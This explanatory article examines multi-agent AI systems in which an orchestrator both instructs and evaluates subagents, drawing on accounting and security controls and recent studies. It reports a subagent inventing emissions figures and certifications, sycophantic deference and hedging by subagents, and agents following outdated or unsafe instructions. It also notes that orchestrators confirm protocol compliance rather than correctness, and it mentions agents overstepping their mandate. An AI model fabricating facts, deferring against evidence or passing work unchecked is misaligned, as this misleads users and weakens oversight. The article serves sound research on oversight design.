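# Separation of duties in multi-agent AI systems where one model instructs and evaluates

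## What does it mean for one model to instruct and evaluate others?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent is such a model plus the software that lets it call tools, run code, observe the result and try again. Organisations increasingly run several agents on one task. In a common layout, one agent, called the orchestrator, splits the task into parts, writes instructions for the other agents and collects their work. The agents that carry out parts of the task on those instructions are called subagents.

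The system then needs a way to decide whether the returned work is good enough. A language model that scores, accepts or rejects work is a judge. The orchestrator is the convenient choice because it already receives the results and has a description of the task it assigned. An orchestrator that also judges its subagents holds the combined role. The alternative is separation of duties, an idea from accounting and computer security, which divides the process so that no single party can both take a step and approve it.

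### One run, from request to result

Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a coding tutorial, includes a complete run of a small system of this kind. The user asks for a product description for a new eco-friendly water bottle. This is the original request, meaning what the user or operator asked for, as distinct from what the orchestrator writes afterwards. In a separate field, the user adds that the buyers are environmentally conscious millennials and that the bottle is plastic-free, insulated and has a lifetime warranty.

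The orchestrator returns a short analysis and three sets of instructions. The first set calls for a technical description with environmental certifications and measurable sustainability figures, the second for an inspirational story about identity and sustainable living, and the third for a practical text about everyday use. The program sends each set to a subagent, along with the one-line request. The orchestrator and the subagents all use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program confirms that none of the three resulting texts is empty, then prints them all.

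Two of the texts have problems. The inspirational one describes a bottle made of "100% recycled ocean-bound plastic", although the product is plastic-free. The prompt templates in the code have a slot for the request but none for the details, so the words "plastic-free" never reached the orchestrator or any subagent.

The technical text had another problem besides the plastic cap. Its instructions required certifications and figures that nobody had supplied, so the subagent made them up. Its many inventions included manufacturing emissions of 2.8 kg of CO₂ equivalent per bottle, 68% below the industry average, and a silver-level Cradle to Cradle certificate.

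The tutorial has no judge, but suppose one were added. Judges commonly score work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. If the orchestrator wrote the rubric from its own instructions, a judge using it would presumably check whether the technical text contains certifications and measurable figures, and the invented ones would earn full marks. The rubric could not cover whether the bottle is plastic-free, because those instructions don't include that requirement. A judge given the whole original request would at least have a chance of catching the ocean plastic, and some reason to ask where the 2.8 kg came from. This is a thought experiment, and nobody measured what either judge would do. A capable orchestrator might well notice the made-up numbers by itself.

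The test for empty output is a mechanical check, meaning that its result doesn't come from a language model. Some kinds of work allow more useful mechanical checks, such as test suites for code and proof checkers for mathematics, but marketing copy mostly doesn't. A search for the word "plastic" would have flagged all three texts, including the practical one, where the word appears only in a complaint about how water tastes.

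### Four duties

The run breaks down into four duties: writing the instructions, doing the work, judging it, and acting on the verdict. The last duty, which is easy to overlook, means passing the work on, sending it back for revision, or discarding it. In the tutorial, a few lines of ordinary code do this by letting everything through. If an orchestrator may overrule an outside judge at any time, the orchestrator still has the power of approval, even if the system diagram shows otherwise.

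Common designs hand out the duties differently:

| Design | Writes the instructions | Does the work | Judges it | Acts on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent, planning for itself | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Water-bottle run | Orchestrator | Subagents | Code, for empty output only | Code |
| Central orchestrator in the combined role | Orchestrator | Subagents | Orchestrator | Orchestrator |
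| Group of peers with no centre | The peers together | The peers | The peers | The peers together |
| Orchestrator with a separate judge | Orchestrator | Subagents | Another model | Orchestrator or code |

In some designs, the model that plans does not also judge the work. An Anthropic system with a planner, a generator and an evaluator is one example.

One model can end up both instructing and evaluating others without anyone choosing that arrangement. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard central orchestrator as an agent that breaks a process into sub-tasks, assigns them, integrates the results, handles exceptions and tracks progress. Evaluation isn't on that list, but an agent can't integrate results or handle exceptions without deciding which results are usable. The orchestrator therefore evaluates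 too, unless a designer deliberately assigns that job elsewhere.

Reid and colleagues make two further points relevant to the combined role. Subagents generally can't see the full task, so they have little basis for noticing when their instructions have drifted from the original request. (In the water-bottle tutorial, the subagents do receive the request line.) And if the orchestrator splits up the task badly, the mistake affects every agent downstream. Reid and colleagues wrote a risk analysis for organisations that deploy such systems and did not run an experiment on the combined role, so their points are best read as reasons to expect trouble, without an estimate of how much.

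An employee whose manager both sets and grades an assignment has a reason to write what the manager wants to read. A subagent may similarly show deference, meaning that it shifts its output toward what the orchestrator seems to prefer without new evidence that the orchestrator is right. Experiments are needed to determine whether subagents do this and whether training on the orchestrator's scores could teach them to, because the division of roles alone can't settle either question.

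### Three overlaps that look alike

"The model is grading itself" is a common complaint about multi-agent systems, and it can refer to three different situations.

A model may score text that it wrote itself. Much of the evidence on biased judges concerns this case, and two terms come from it. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate output it actually produced higher than its quality warrants. Self-attribution bias is a judge's tendency to rate the same work higher when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. A judge could show either bias without the other, because the apparent author of a text may not be its actual author.

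A model may instead judge work that it ordered. In this combined role, the orchestrator has written the instructions, which set the standard it judges by, and a different agent has written the text. The concern specific to this role is that the orchestrator will reward text for following its instructions even where they departed from the original request. The instructions did depart from the request in a small way when they demanded carbon figures that nobody had for a bottle.

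Finally, two agents may be copies of one model in separate contexts. A model's context is the text it can use when it produces an answer, including its instructions and the conversation so far. The water-bottle run made four calls to one model, one for the orchestrator and three for the subagents, and no subagent received what the others had written. Such copies share all their training, but each sees only the parts of the others' conversations that the program passes along. Models in the same family overlap more loosely, since they come from one developer and share training data, methods or a base model. The tutorial suggests combining models from one family as a next step, with Claude Opus as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Haiku for the subagents.

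In practice, these overlaps can occur together. When one model fills every role and the orchestrator also judges, the judge is scoring work that it ordered from a copy of itself. If it then passes a bad text, the cause might be a preference for its own style, a bias toward work done to its own instructions, or a gap in knowledge that both copies share. To isolate the effect of having ordered the work, an experimenter would need to keep the judging model and the text fixed and vary only whether the judge had written the instructions. Few experiments have tested this directly.

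Findings on self-preference therefore apply only partly to a model that both instructs and evaluates. They apply fairly directly when the subagent runs on the orchestrator's own model, less clearly when it runs on another model from the same family, and perhaps hardly at all when it runs on another developer's model. The orchestrator writes the instructions whichever model the subagent runs on.

### Separation of duties in accounting and computer security

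Accountants usually call separation of duties "segregation of duties". According to the University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)*, its purpose is to ensure that no one, alone or in a group, has a job that lets them both make a mistake or commit fraud and hide it. The university's auditors list three duties to keep apart: custody of assets, authorisation of transactions affecting them, and recording of those transactions. *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, adds verification as a fourth.

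OpenStax's *Describe Internal Controls within an Organization*, part of an accounting textbook, uses a frozen-yogurt shop as an example. One employee counts the cash at closing time and reconciles it with the day's sales. A different employee recounts the money and prepares the bank deposit. This stops a thief from covering a theft with a false entry. It also catches honest miscounts, which matters more for the comparison with language models, because an orchestrator can approve the consequences of its own mistake without any bad intentions.

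Separation of duties is a widespread rule, but the research behind it is thin. It has its own heading in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rules that the US Government Accountability Office sets for federal agencies, yet Kobelsky (2014) observed in *A Conceptual Model for Segregation of Duties* that there had been only limited research on it. The practice's long history is some reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't measure how well the practice works among people, let alone among models.

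Computer security adopted a closely related idea in the 1970s under the name "separation of privilege". Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, pointed out in 1973 that the two-key principle of a bank's safe-deposit box also applies to computer systems. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The principle is easy to apply to agents because it allows programs to hold keys.

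In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of separation of duty into computer security. Military security policy had concentrated on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about keeping their records correct. Their model combined transactions that can change data only in approved ways with separation of duty among the people who run them. Its basic rule was that a person who may create or certify a transaction procedure may not execute it. The paper prompted a workshop that October, whose proceedings are available as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

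The modern official statement of separation of duties is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access rights that support the separation. One of its examples is that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audits. The access-rights requirement matters for multi-agent systems because removing the orchestrator's ability to mark work as accepted would separate its duties, whereas a prompt asking it to judge impartially would not.

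The combined role violates separation of duties less than it might seem at first. The subagent does the work and the orchestrator checks it, so the worker does not approve its own output. Managers in plenty of well-run offices also assign work and then review it. ISACA's *Implementing Segregation of Duties* allows a firm to merge operational duties such as custody and recording, for reasons of economy, provided that authorisation or verification stays independent. But the combined role leaves the instructions unchecked. The orchestrator that wrote them is the only party that evaluates the result, and it may well judge the result against those same instructions. Clark and Wilson's rule comes closest to addressing this gap, since it keeps the author of a procedure away from a later step in its use.

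Separation of duties also assumes that the parties don't collude. AC-5 says the control reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". If the yogurt shop's two employees agree to split the cash, the second count is worthless. This weakness is tolerable among people because they have to agree to collude, and proposing it is risky. But copies of one model may make the same mistake in separate contexts without communicating, and these correlated errors would defeat the second check about as thoroughly as collusion would.

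The NIST catalogue has a stricter standard that fits the problem better, although it covers filters that inspect data passing between secure networks. It requires independent filters to run as separate system processes and to use different code bases and supporting libraries, such as image libraries from two vendors. By analogy, a second copy of the orchestrator's model in a fresh context would meet the requirement for separate processes but not the one for different code.

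NIST has not said how AC-5 should apply to agents. It plans to adapt the catalogue for AI, including multi-agent systems, under the title *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence"). As of October 2026, the project had posted a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no draft for multi-agent systems.

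## Which errors get past a judge that wrote the instructions?

A subagent can produce bad work because it departed from sound instructions, for instance by skipping a step (an execution error), or because it followed instructions that misstated the original request (an instruction error). A judge that compares the work with the instructions has a fair chance of catching an execution error but very little chance of catching an instruction error, because in that case the work matches the instructions.

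*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports some clear instruction errors in a study of web search. Each prompt asked for several independent facts, such as the release years of five titles, and the same model served as orchestrator and subagent in separate contexts. One of the titles was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, instead asked its subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song but doesn't answer the user's question.

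Another title was *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. GPT-5 asked for the year of the most notable film or short film of that name. The subagent found the novel in its search results three times but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that year as its final answer.

The orchestrator had the original request in its context the whole time. The request was a bare list of titles that didn't mention books, but the other titles were books too, and a fresh reader might have inferred that the whole list was books.

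These mistakes were concentrated where the model lacked knowledge. When GPT-5 had to delegate, 93% of the details it added about the medium (novel, film, song) were correct for books published before its training cutoff, compared with 6% for books published after it. The same gap weakens the judging, because an orchestrator that doesn't know a novel is less able to notice that 2015 is the wrong year for it. Across all four models, orchestrators challenged only about 3% of their subagents' answers and asked again for another 7 to 9%. The orchestrator in this experiment both instructs and evaluates, since it decides whether to use each answer. But Stojanovska and colleagues didn't compare it with a separate judge, so nobody knows how many of these errors one would have caught.

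Stronger models seem to omit fewer necessary details when they turn a request into instructions. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator interviewed a simulated business user and then directed a coding subagent, which saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. The researchers checked whether the subagent had received the exact field names that the finished program needed. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator knew the name of the field that carries attached documents but never passed it on. As a result, one program for reviewing contracts never opened the contract. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each had 18 relevant builds and never omitted the name, while the weaker GPT-OSS-120B omitted it in 8 of 18. The audit checked only literal field names, so it missed any business rules or user answers that the orchestrator failed to pass on.

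Srivastava and colleagues also traced 25 failures involving the fields that the program had to return. In 19, the orchestrator had never asked the user which fields were needed, and in the other 6, a subagent had the names but got them wrong. The orchestrator also tested and submitted the finished work, but this audit covered what it passed on, not how well it judged.

Broader counts are harder to use. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a breakdown by Cemri and colleagues that attributes about 42% of multi-agent system failures to specification and system design. That category also includes vague roles and missing stopping rules, so it isn't a rate of instruction errors. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, misread intent made up 27% of the misalignments and faulty code 18%. Those figures come from agents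 serving developers directly, but they suggest that models often misread what people want, and an orchestrator also has to interpret a request before passing it on.

### Verification and validation

Engineers call the two checks verification and validation. NASA's guidance on systems engineering defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, down to each "shall" statement. Validation shows that the product serves its intended purpose in its intended environment and meets the expectations of the customer and other stakeholders. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, express verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

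Checking a subagent's work against the orchestrator's instructions is verification, and the song's release year would pass. Checking the work against the original request is closer to validation, but the request itself may leave out things the user needs. In the *AppSci-Bench* interviews, the best model drew out 65% of the requirements that the simulated user was holding back, while people doing the same job drew out 83%. A judge can't find a missing requirement by rereading the request, so somebody has to ask the user.

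NASA's software rules also make project managers validate the requirements. The equivalent for agents would be to compare the instructions with the original request before any subagent starts. This should take little effort, since it usually means reading two short texts, and it catches the error before subagents waste work on it.

### An invented example with 100 tasks

In this example with invented numbers, an orchestrator hands out 100 tasks. It gives faulty instructions for 10 of them, and the subagent follows those instructions. The other 90 tasks have sound instructions, but the subagent does 18 of them badly. That makes 28 pieces of bad work, 18 from execution errors and 10 from instruction errors.

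Suppose a judge that holds only the instructions catches 80% of the execution errors and 5% of the instruction errors. It lets through 18 × 0.20 = 3.6 execution errors and 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 instruction errors, or 13.1 in all. A judge that holds the original request also catches 80% of the execution errors, but it catches 60% of the instruction errors. It lets through 3.6 execution errors and 10 × 0.40 = 4 instruction errors, or 7.6 in all.

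| What the judge holds | Execution errors passed | Instruction errors passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, orchestrator as judge | 3.6 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| Instructions only, second model as judge | 3.6 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| Instructions only, second model that catches every execution error | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Original request | 3.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

Bringing in a second model gains nothing on instruction errors here if that model receives only the orchestrator's instructions. Even a flawless checker of execution would let through 9.5 errors, more than an ordinary judge that can read the request. So what the judge knows matters as well as who it is. (Two judges in sequence might do better than one, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.)

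It isn't obvious which row the combined role belongs in. An orchestrator usually has the request, so it doesn't have to judge by the instructions alone. But it may judge the answer using the same interpretation of the request that it used to write the instructions. If GPT-5 read a title as the name of a song when it wrote the instructions, it may well do so again when it evaluates the answer. Experiments on judges that write their own criteria can measure how strong this tendency is in general.

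A designer can try to keep the reviewer from repeating the plan's misreading of a request. Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, describe a system that stores the original request separately from the plan, which may change during the run. A reviewer then checks results against the request. While refining the system, they changed the reviewer's prompt so that the reviewer works out the relevant facts again from the original conversation instead of relying on the plan's interpretation.

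In Joshi and colleagues' system, the reviewer for medical questions starts from a copy of the planner's session, so it is very close to the combined role, except that its prompt sets a different standard for judging. They tested the system only as a whole, so the effect of that change to the prompt is unknown.

The judge also needs to see the work. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) showed judges recorded agent runs in full, then again with part of the work hidden behind a delegation, leaving only the assignment and the returned result visible. Of the verdicts that had been correct, 30.9% became wrong or unusable. Across this and two other ways of hiding evidence, restoring it recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. None of these judges had written the instructions, but an orchestrator often sees only the assignment and the result too. In the web-search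 study, the orchestrator received only the subagents' final answers, so the three sightings of the right book never reached it.

### When the subagent is right to depart from its instructions

Suppose the subagent searching for *The Calamity Club* had instead replied, "2026. This is a novel by Kathryn Stockett, and I found no film with this title," and the judge had scored it with a rubric drawn from the instructions. The rubric gives one point each for identifying a film with exactly that title, giving the film's release year, and giving a single year. The correct reply would earn one point out of three. A confident sentence about a film from 1913 would earn all three, unless the judge looked the film up.

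Besides giving a correct reply a low score, the orchestrator may send it back with a reminder to find the film, and the revision may replace the right answer with a wrong one. In a hypothetical variant of the 100 tasks, the subagent notices the fault in 3 of the 10 faulty sets of instructions and does what the user wanted instead. A judge that has only the instructions and flags 80% of departures from them would reject, on average, 2.4 of those 3 good results.

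Subagents may not often notice errors in their instructions. Reid and colleagues expect an agent to accept flawed input from another agent uncritically, where a human colleague might question it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that act on false premises, describes a related failure in coding, where agents frequently follow a user's plausible but mistaken theory of what causes a bug. To catch either kind of error, a subagent needs to trust what it finds over what its instructions say.

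However, a judge that assumed every departure from the plan was an improvement would do badly. In *OptAgent* (2026), a system for running buildings, specialist subagents followed the orchestrator's plan in 82.7% of test cases, and departures were mostly associated with lower accuracy. Accuracy fell most when a specialist left out a tool that the plan called for. This doesn't prove that following the plan helped, because harder cases might have caused both the departures and the failures.

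One remedy is to score compliance and usefulness separately. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one judge to assess whether an agent followed its plan and another to assess whether the result met the user's goal, because an agent can follow a plan strictly without solving the user's problem. The paper's full set of specialised judges found 267 of 281 human-marked errors in runs of a manager agent and a search agent, while a single general judge found at most 154. The set also included several other judges, so separating plan from goal can't account for the whole difference, and none of the judges was the orchestrator.

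It also helps if the subagent reports what it changed. If it writes "I treated this as a book because the search results did," the judge can check that against the original request. The scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which concerns agents that do more than they should, similarly treats a departure from an agent's mandate more leniently when the agent discloses it.

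### The case for combining the roles

Despite the problems described so far, the orchestrator has advantages as a judge. The most important is that it knows the whole plan, including why it narrowed each assignment. The original request describes the finished product, so a judge that sees only the request can't tell what a single part was supposed to contain. It might reject a good chapter for lacking a budget when another subagent is writing the budget.

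Someone also has to judge whether the parts fit together. Suppose one subagent's program stores dates as day and month, and another's reads them as month and day. Each program may satisfy its own instructions, and a judge looking at either one alone would find nothing wrong. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for failures in which every agent is right and the team is still wrong. In its experiments, supplying the missing information removed these failures, but varying how the models ran did not. An orchestrator is the natural place to keep that information. Another agent could keep it instead, but would need nearly everything the orchestrator has.

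A separate judge needs the request, any later answers from the user, the plan and the work itself, and some of that can get lost or garbled in the handover. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) notes that in a system that separates coordination from detection, a handover can fail or the receiving agent can misinterpret it. jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) reports a similar argument from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition argues that small details get lost as tasks pass between agents, so every agent should ideally receive the full record of what the others did.

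Srivastava and colleagues' audit gives this argument some support. When one agent both read the specification and wrote the code, all three models they tested that way read the attached documents. That result favours fewer handovers of any kind, including the one that created the instruction errors. The audit didn't test whether handing work to a separate judge causes similar losses.

The last advantage is accountability. When one agent plans the work and accepts it, an operator investigating a failure knows which agent to examine, and there is no dispute to settle between an orchestrator and a separate judge over whether to proceed. But this accountability is worth having only if the agent actually checked the work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), which looks at agents that write software, warns that orchestrators there typically confirm only that an agent followed the protocol and reached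 a declared end state, not that the output is correct or fits its purpose.

Partial separation keeps some of these benefits. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the planner writes checks for each subtask, some in Python and some in ordinary language, and separate verifiers apply them. The checks give the verifiers the planner's view of the whole task, but they also pass on any misreading of the request.

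Whether the advantages outweigh the risk depends largely on how often the instructions are wrong. In the invented example, a separate judge might have the request but understand the plan less well, and so miss more execution errors. With 18 execution errors and 10 faulty sets of instructions, its catch rate on execution errors could fall from 80% to just under 50% before it let through as many errors in total as an orchestrator judging by its instructions alone. With only 2 faulty sets, it would reach that point at about 74%.

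Having one model both instruct and evaluate is most defensible when the instructions barely reinterpret the request. For example, splitting forty files among subagents for translation leaves little room to misstate what the user wants. The arrangement also suits work whose parts depend heavily on one another, such as a set of changes to one program, provided that the tests come from the user or existed before the run. Tests that the orchestrator wrote from its own instructions could repeat its mistake. It is also reasonable to skip a separate evaluator for drafts that the user will read straight away, since the user then validates them.

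A separate judge that has the request, the plan and a record of the work is probably worth the extra handover when a request is long and has many constraints that could get lost, or when the subject is newer than the orchestrator's training data. The case for one is strongest when accepting the work triggers something that nobody can undo, such as a payment or the deletion of records.

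## Do subagents defer to the orchestrator that directs them?

A subagent that has found the right year for *The Calamity Club* might abandon it if the orchestrator sends the answer back and insists on a film. The question here is whether a subagent defers within a single run, when it isn't being trained and has only the text in its context to go on. Training on the orchestrator's scores might also teach deference, but that is a separate question. In the closest experiment so far, a writing agent that had to revise its report kept most of the text and softened its claims. It's much less clear whether the manager's authority caused this, because models also give way to peers and some of the criticism may have been right.

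### Telling deference from correction

A subagent defers when it changes its answer because the orchestrator objected, without being given new evidence. For example, it answers 2026, the orchestrator replies only "I think it's 1913", and it switches to 1913. It is not deferring if it answers 1913 and switches to 2026 after the orchestrator replies that the publisher's page gives that date. In a transcript, both cases look like an agent accepting feedback.

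Questions with known answers help to distinguish deference from justified correction if the experimenter counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. A subagent that never changed its answer would ignore every valid correction, even though it would look independent. A good subagent often gives up wrong answers but rarely gives up right ones.

Testing whether authority matters also requires keeping the wording of the objection fixed and changing only the sender. In an invented example, subagents that hold a right answer abandon it 5% of the time when a neutral message asks them to check again, 20% of the time when another subagent writes "I think it's 1913", and 35% of the time when the orchestrator writes the same sentence. Of those 35 points, 5 come from the subagents' tendency to change their answers when asked to recheck, 15 from their readiness to agree with anyone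 who objects, and only 15 from the orchestrator's position. A researcher who tested only the orchestrator's message would attribute all 35 to authority.

Even those last 15 points might be partly reasonable. An orchestrator often sees more of the task than a subagent does, so even its unsupported opinion carries a little weight. That justification doesn't apply when the orchestrator knows less than the subagent, as with GPT-5 and the recent novels.

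### An experiment on the power to order revisions

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two kinds of team that wrote business reports about gaming laptops. Both had a Researcher who gathered product specifications and customer reviews, an Analyst who looked for patterns, a Writer who wrote the report, a Critic who reviewed it, and a Manager who passed the work along. In the hierarchical team, the Manager could also reject any worker's output and require that worker to revise it, up to twice per run. In the flat team, the Manager could only comment, and its prompt stated that it had no authority to make anyone redo their work.

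Each team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, for a total of 86 runs. The workers' prompts, tools and data were identical. The researchers drew the model for each role at random from a pool of five, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the same assignment for both reports on a laptop. The same five models then scored every report from 1 to 5. "Utility" averaged the scores for actionable recommendations, root-cause analysis and strategic depth, while "writing clarity" averaged those for structure, coherence and conciseness.

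The Manager in this setup came close to holding the combined role. It wrote the revision orders and judged the results, but the researchers had written the workers' original instructions, and the Critic shared the judging.

| Measure | Flat team | Team whose manager could order revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility (1 to 5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
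| Length of report, in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used per report | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time per report, in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat team did better on utility (d = 0.42, p = 0.009) and clarity (d = 0.34, p = 0.030), where d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The hierarchical team's reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and the team used 51.5% more tokens.

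The quality gaps are small, at about 0.09 points each on a five-point scale. The hedging gap is also small, at about two extra hedging words in a thousand-word report, though it looks larger as a percentage. The extra cost is the most substantial difference in the table, and it came with no improvement on any of the quality measures.

### What the drafts show

Agachan and colleagues also recovered all 77 drafts that the Writer produced in the hierarchical runs. The first drafts closely matched the flat team's reports on the same laptops. They had 3.57 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 3.30 in the flat reports (p = 0.46), and didn't differ detectably in length or variety of vocabulary.

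In 31 runs the Writer then revised its draft. Hedging words rose from 3.50 to 5.45 per 1,000 between the first and second drafts, and the text grew by an average of 38 words. But in the median revision, 88% of the new draft was carried over in the same order from the old one. None of the 34 revisions was a substantial rewrite, and one made no changes.

Agachan and colleagues see this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please others at the expense of accuracy. In their view, the Writer kept its analysis without reconsidering it when the order came, but committed to it less firmly.

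A more charitable explanation is that the Writer was correcting claims the Critic had questioned. In all 31 runs the Writer revised only after the Critic had reviewed the draft, and the Critic had a tool that labelled claims as verified, partly verified or unverified. The flat team's run always ended with the Critic's review, so no flat report took the Critic's comments into account. If the Critic flagged a claim that the customer reviews only partly supported, changing "the fan fails because of dust" to "the fan may fail because of dust" would be a warranted correction. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that a count of hedging words can't distinguish good caution from evasion.

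The experiment therefore shows that an extra round of criticism and revision added hedges, but not how much of the effect came from the Manager's authority. A useful third condition would have been a flat team whose Writer could choose to revise after the Critic's review. The two Managers also differed in more than their power, since the hierarchical one read the whole record of the run and could depart from the fixed order of work, while the flat one reviewed only the latest output.

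Revision is linked less strongly to lower quality than to hedging. The comparison of drafts used measures of the text, not the judges' scores, so it can't show that a first draft was better than its revision. Among the finished hierarchical reports, each extra revision loop was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity, but the Manager chose which drafts to send back and may have sent weak ones back more often. Much of the drop also comes from three runs in which the Manager asked for a third revision and hit the limit. Without those runs, the drop is 0.07 points. In the 11 runs where the Manager ordered no revisions, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

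The judges didn't agree much either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity and 0.22 to 0.30 for utility. Still, all five favoured the flat team on utility, and that result holds when any one judge is removed. The clarity result is less robust, because GPT-5.4 leaned the other way and removing any of three other judges raises the p-value above 0.05.

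Two people compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team wrote each one. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, close to chance. One preferred it in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19. Readers might not share the judges' dislike of the revised reports.

Workers faced no penalty for ignoring the Manager, which makes the Writer's compliance more striking. But an orchestrator in a real system can often discard a subagent's work or reassign the task, and this experiment can't show whether a subagent told of this would defer more.

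### Does the sender's rank matter?

Some experiments vary only the signs of an agent's authority. They come closer to isolating the effect of authority, but none of them tests an orchestrator that both instructs and evaluates subagents.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that kept the agents' roles, prompts and objectives the same and varied features of their interaction, such as a cue that one agent had authority. With this cue, later agents consistently dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position. In several cases the later safeguards also failed, because the agents treated the authority's view as decisive and didn't weigh the evidence again. This looks more like deference than warranted correction, since the abandoned plans already met the standards.

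The kind of authority may matter too. *Belief in Authority* (2026) studied agents that discuss and evaluate texts together. It traced their bias towards authority to the role labels themselves, because the same pattern appeared when the experimenters controlled what the agents said. Labels that suggested expertise or personal standing had more influence than labels that suggested a formal right to command. An orchestrator's power over a subagent is mostly formal, so a subagent might defer more to a "senior database expert" than to a "manager". The agents' behaviour was less servile than "deference" suggests. Outcomes drifted towards the agents with authority because those agents held their positions while ordinary agents were flexible.

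A subagent can also defer to an outdated instruction. Huang and colleagues found that agents with fixed roles tended to keep following outdated or unsafe instructions when they should have asked for clarification. Performance was worst when the assignment was moderately ambiguous. Agents could follow a very clear assignment and adapted to a very vague one, but with a moderately ambiguous one, their attempts to adapt conflicted with their orders. Such assignments are probably common when an orchestrator condenses a long request.

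### Flat and hierarchical teams

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, found that flat teams were on average 5.26 percentage points more accurate than hierarchical ones, as might be expected if deference to a manager were a serious problem. In the flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered a question separately, read each other's answers over several rounds and then voted. In the hierarchical teams, a leader both instructed and evaluated the other agents. It wrote tailored instructions for them, reviewed their answers and made the final decision, and it could override the majority.

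All the agents ran on models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. A weak leader may write poor instructions or overrule good answers. The comparison can't separate those failures from deference by the subordinates, and voting has advantages of its own.

By contrast, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *OrgAgent* that a layered team beat a flat team of peers on two tests with all three models they tried. The tests were SQuAD 2.0, which measures reading comprehension, and MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In the layered team, the top layer plans, the middle layer drafts and reviews, and the bottom layer prepares and checks the final answer. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 31.1 to 63.1. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries, the flat team won with two of the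 three models.

Wang and colleagues call their system a hierarchy, but it is poor evidence for the combined role of instructing and evaluating. The agents that plan don't review the draft or finalise the answer, so the system separates duties to a fair degree.

The scoring may also have helped the layered team. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue use an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference answer) and recall R (the share of the reference answer's words that are in the answer) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the reference answer has two words and a team gives both of them in a ten-word sentence, then P = 0.2, R = 1 and F1 = 0.33. A final layer that trims answers to the required format could therefore raise the score a lot without improving the reasoning. The flat team had the same answer-writing agent, but as one peer among several. The layered team,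 in its standard setting, also declined 19% to 37% of the questions that the passage didn't answer, while the flat team declined at most 3%.

The studies' opposite findings on compute use don't conflict, because each study means something different by "flat". Agachan and colleagues use the word for a single pass with no revision, which takes little compute. In Wang and colleagues' study, it means a discussion among seven peers, which takes a lot of compute, and their layered team used 46% to 79% fewer tokens.

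### Does hierarchy help when the manager can check the answer?

To explain the disagreement, Agachan and colleagues propose that a manager's power to order revisions should help when the manager can verify the work and hurt when it can only offer an opinion. They suggest that a failed check, rather than the manager, should trigger revision. Their experiment barely tests this idea, because only the laptop specifications had clear right answers and 85 of the 86 reports got all of them right, leaving the manager almost nothing to fix.

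The other studies don't support the idea in its simplest form. Muralidharan and colleagues used tests with fixed answers, and the flat teams' advantage was statistically significant on two of them, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. MuSR also has fixed answers, and the layered team lost on it with two models.

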